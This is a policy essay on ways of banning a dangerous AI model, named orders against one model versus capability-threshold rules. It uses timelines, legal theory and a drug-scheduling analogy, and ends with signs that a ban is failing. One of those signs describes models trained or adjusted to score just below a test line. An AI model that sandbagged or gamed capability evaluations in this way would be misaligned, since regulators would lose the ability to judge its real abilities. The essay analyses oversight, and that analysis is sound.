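| Evidence | A written test record, with the same test run on three rival models | Two rounds of testing, with public safeguards on for hosted models and off for models that users will download |
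| Notice | Reasons for Northgate at once; the kind of danger and the expiry date for the public within a day | The authority publishes the line and a practice test 90 days before the rule applies |
| Appeal | A judge reviews the evidence within 10 days, while the order stays in force | A second laboratory repeats the test within 30 days, and a court can then review the result |
| Expiry | 90 days, renewable only on new test results | One year, unless the authority reviews the line and renews it |
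| Lifting | Kestrel passes a repeat test with better safeguards, or an equally able model becomes free to download | The model passes a repeat test |

The named order covers every version of Kestrel for the same reason that Commerce named both Fable and Mythos. Its derivatives clause borrows from the FRONTIER Act, and Cursor's Composer 2 shows why a new product name should make no difference. Officials can apply the clause only as well as they can recognize models derived from Kestrel, and identity tests produce many false matches in a large search. The threshold rule depends less on a model's origin, because a copy that keeps Kestrel's skill will fail the capability test under any name. It still needs a derivatives clause to stop someone from selling a compressed Kestrel before the authority tests it.

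The exception for safety testers is a response to the June shutdown, which interrupted the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation. The exception also lets examiners compare Kestrel with suspected derivatives. Like the TikTok law, both drafts apply to hosts, not users. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Northgate's servers are such a chokepoint for Kestrel.

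The trigger and evidence clauses respond to the argument over Fable's jailbreak. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments", since every developer's safeguards have such holes. The named order therefore depends on whether Kestrel gives the public a dangerous capability that rival models don't, which requires testing those models. If two equally dangerous models are on sale, each developer can point to the other's, so officials would have to name both at once. The threshold rule borrows its power to call in smaller models from the EU, in order to cover distilled models.

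The named order requires a public reason because Commerce never told the public what danger it saw in June, and an early hearing because Legion's lawsuit ended before a judge could rule. The clause on lifting the ban is modeled on South Korea's dealings with DeepSeek, because the company made changes once it knew which ones would get it back on the market. The clause also ends the ban on Kestrel if an equally capable model becomes free to download, much as the repealed control on weights exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. The threshold rule expires after a year because the encryption limits stayed the same for too long.

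### Five developers in 240 days

Other models will soon match Kestrel's skill. Suppose five developers reach the same capability on days 0, 60, 120, 150 and 180, and each releases its model that day. The fourth publishes its weights. Under named orders, officials need 14 days after each release to issue an order, which then stays in force. Under the threshold rule, the authority tests every model before release but makes one mistake, passing the third model and taking 45 days to notice.

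| Developer | Named orders | Threshold rule | Threshold rule, fourth developer out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Days 0–14 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Second | Days 60–74 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Third | Days 120–134 | Days 120–165 | Days 120–165 |
| Fourth (publishes weights) | Days 150–240 | Blocked | Days 150–240 |
| Fifth | Days 180–194 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Days on which the public has the capability | 132 | 45 | 120 |

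The totals count each day once, including the 15 days in the last column when the third and fourth models overlap. The fifth model adds no days under named orders because the fourth model's weights are already public.

One publication accounts for 90 of the 132 days under named orders. If all five models were hosted, the capability would be open for 70 days under named orders and 45 under the threshold rule, a much smaller difference. If officials heard about the fourth model in advance and named it before publication, the total under named orders would fall to 56 days. Early warning therefore matters more in this example than the form of the ban. The kind of model that the test misses also matters. If the authority wrongly passed the fourth model instead of the third, the capability would be open for 90 days.

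The example favors the threshold rule because the rule is ready on day 0. If a government began writing the rule that day, finished on day 180 and did nothing in the meantime, the capability would remain available for all 240 days. The count also excludes safe models that the test holds back by mistake.

### Rules, standards and orders to one firm

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. A speed limit of 60 is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, and a driver may learn what it required only from a judge. Rules usually cost more to write but less to follow and apply, so they save money overall when the same situation keeps coming up. Suppose a capability test costs $20 million to develop and $1 million to run on each model, while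 investigating each model separately costs $5 million. The two approaches cost the same for five models, but for ten, the test costs $30 million and the investigations $50 million.

A named order is as precise as a rule, but as with a standard, the developer learns what it prohibits only after the release. A published standard at least lets a developer guess how officials will apply it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on such a standard in September 2026, a general duty of care for AI companies combined with a power to block unsafe models. Anthropic had much less basis for a guess in June, because few people expected Commerce to apply a regulation about military intelligence to a chatbot.

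Kaplow also separates the question of when a law's content is set from how complex the law is. A compute threshold is a simple rule and a two-round capability test is a complicated one, but a government can publish both in advance. Critics who object that thresholds miss small, dangerous models are mostly objecting to simple rules. A more detailed rule can catch more of those models, though it takes more work.

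The legal philosopher Lon Fuller proposed eight requirements for a government's commands to count as law. They include that laws be general, public and possible to obey, and that officials follow them in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* also lists generality, clarity, publicity and stability among the formal principles of the rule of law.

A secret order falls short on publicity even if its target has a copy, because Northgate's customers cannot plan around it and rival developers cannot tell whether their own next model is at risk. The Cato Institute argued that the June letter would leave laboratories constantly worried about being next. The letter also did badly on Fuller's requirement that a law be possible to obey, since Anthropic could comply only by shutting out everyone. The TikTok law was public and clear, but for a year it failed Fuller's last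 requirement, that officials follow the law as announced, because the President told them to ignore it.

An order against a single firm can satisfy generality. A court judgment, for example, names one party but applies a law that covers everyone. Officials could defend an order against Kestrel the same way if they had published a standard beforehand and were prepared to apply it to the next model. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless" and noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models.

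There is a serious case for discretion in an emergency. Legislators write rules for dangers they can foresee, and a new model may pose one that nobody thought to test for. Publishing the details could teach attackers the technique. A needless two-week shutdown costs money and disrupts customers' work, but waiting two weeks could be worse if an attacker gets into a hospital network in that time. The order itself can still be public and include an end date.

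### Banning drugs by name and by class

Drug control offers useful evidence from outside AI because chemists have spent years designing new substances to get around bans. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, and its analogues are drugs with a related chemical structure. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to ban these analogues one by one. Each ban typically took over a year, and new analogues appeared in the meantime, according to *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Prosecutors could use a general law against unnamed analogues, but they had to prove in each case that the drug's structure and effects were similar to those of a banned one. Officials told GAO that such trials turned into a "battle of the experts".

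In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of fentanyl analogues, defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. It identified 26 new analogues in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after. Laboratory reports of analogues not banned by name fell from 7,058 in 2016–17 to 787 in 2018–19.

That fall of 89% is misleading because the later count leaves out 11 analogues that the DEA had banned by name shortly before the class order. Adding back the 5,065 reports of those 11 reduces the fall to about 17%. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds rose from 28,464 to 43,967. GAO did not determine what caused the changes. Its figures fit the idea that a class ban discourages new variants, but they don't show that such a ban reduces the trade.

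A class can also include harmless members. Human Rights Watch (2021) objected that chemical structure alone cannot predict a drug's effect on the brain, and that people could face prosecution over substances with no potential for abuse.

*Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared British and Chinese bans by looking at drugs found after deaths in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from 2007 to 2022. China, the main source of many of these drugs, banned the synthetic cannabinoid 5F-ADB by name in 2018. Detections fell from 50 that year to 5 the next. Over the same period, detections of three newer synthetic cannabinoids rose from 4 to 49, offsetting the whole decline.

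In May 2021 China banned many families of synthetic cannabinoids by their structure. Detections of all synthetic cannabinoids fell from 112 that year to 14 in 2022. Britain had outlawed the supply of almost any psychoactive substance in 2016, yet detections of synthetic cannabinoids later reached their two highest peaks. A broad definition seems to have helped only when the government could act against the manufacturers. The threshold rule in the 240-day example has the same weakness if the fourth developer is abroad.

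Rock and colleagues did not run statistical tests, because the bans came too close together, and they acknowledge that prices, policing and users' preferences may have contributed. They also found signs that older drugs were replacing the banned ones, such as a sharp rise in cocaine detections after the 2016 British law. Substitution also occurs among opioids. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* links the American and Chinese bans on fentanyl analogues to the spread of nitazenes, opioids with an unrelated structure.

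The comparison between drugs and AI models fails in several ways. People use up drugs, so banning production eventually empties the market, while published weights can be copied forever. Chemists often create a new analogue because of a ban, but AI developers would pursue Kestrel's skill anyway, since it is valuable for defense and general programming. A laboratory can also determine a drug's structure far more reliably than an examiner can determine what a model can do.

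The fentanyl class is also closer to a derivatives clause than to a capability threshold, because it covers chemical relatives of fentanyl, just as a derivatives clause covers models that inherit Kestrel's weights. A model that another company trained independently is more like a nitazene, an opioid that has similar effects but isn't chemically related to fentanyl. To cover that model, the law has to define the danger by its effect, which experts will dispute.

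### Short orders that need a test to survive

A government can combine the two drafts. It prohibits Kestrel's release by name at once, and the order lapses after 90 days unless Kestrel also fails a general test that applies to every developer. Officials get the speed of a named order, but they have to produce a standard they are willing to apply to Northgate's competitors. The 90-day period should pause if Northgate refuses to provide the model for testing, because otherwise the company could wait for the order to lapse.

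In the 240-day example, suppose officials name the first two models after 14 days each and have the general test ready by day 90. The test then blocks the later models before release, except the third, which is available for 45 days because of the same mistake. The capability is available for 73 days in total, instead of 132 under named orders alone. A threshold rule that existed from the start would reduce this to 45 days, but a government surprised by a new danger will not have such a rule.

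Denmark, the UK and Israel have temporarily banned new substances while assessing them, according to *Synthetic Cathinone and Cannabinoid Designer Drugs Pose a Major Risk*. The DEA's class order was also temporary. It was due to end after two years, but Congress kept extending it and then made the class ban permanent in July 2025, as Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling* reports. A lapse clause for AI should therefore require a test result for any extension, not just another vote or signature.

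Another combination puts a general duty on all developers and keeps named orders for emergencies. A bipartisan House bill sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The kill switch would make a named order quicker to carry out, but only on a hosted model.

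A government could also vary who loses access. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos in June, he wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An order against Kestrel could start by closing public access while letting hospitals and power companies keep using the model to find their own weaknesses. But each added partner makes a leak more likely, as Mistral found when an employee of an early-access customer leaked Miqu.

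### Signs that a ban is failing

The authority should record how people use Kestrel and its rivals before the ban starts, because most of these signs show up only as a change:

- Officials have to name new models more and more often. Three more orders in the three months after Kestrel's would suggest that the skill has spread and that naming cannot keep up.
- Test results bunch just below the line. If six models break into nine of the 20 systems and none breaks into ten or eleven, developers are probably training or adjusting their models to pass.
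- Users move to an equivalent product within days, as TikTok's users did with RedNote.
- Renamed or compressed copies return to hosting sites soon after each takedown.
- Developers release first in countries without the rule, and domestic users reach those models through VPNs or foreign hosts.
- The government hands out more exemptions, promises not to penalize violations, or renews the order without new test results.
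- Security researchers report losing access, while investigators keep finding the banned skill in real attacks.
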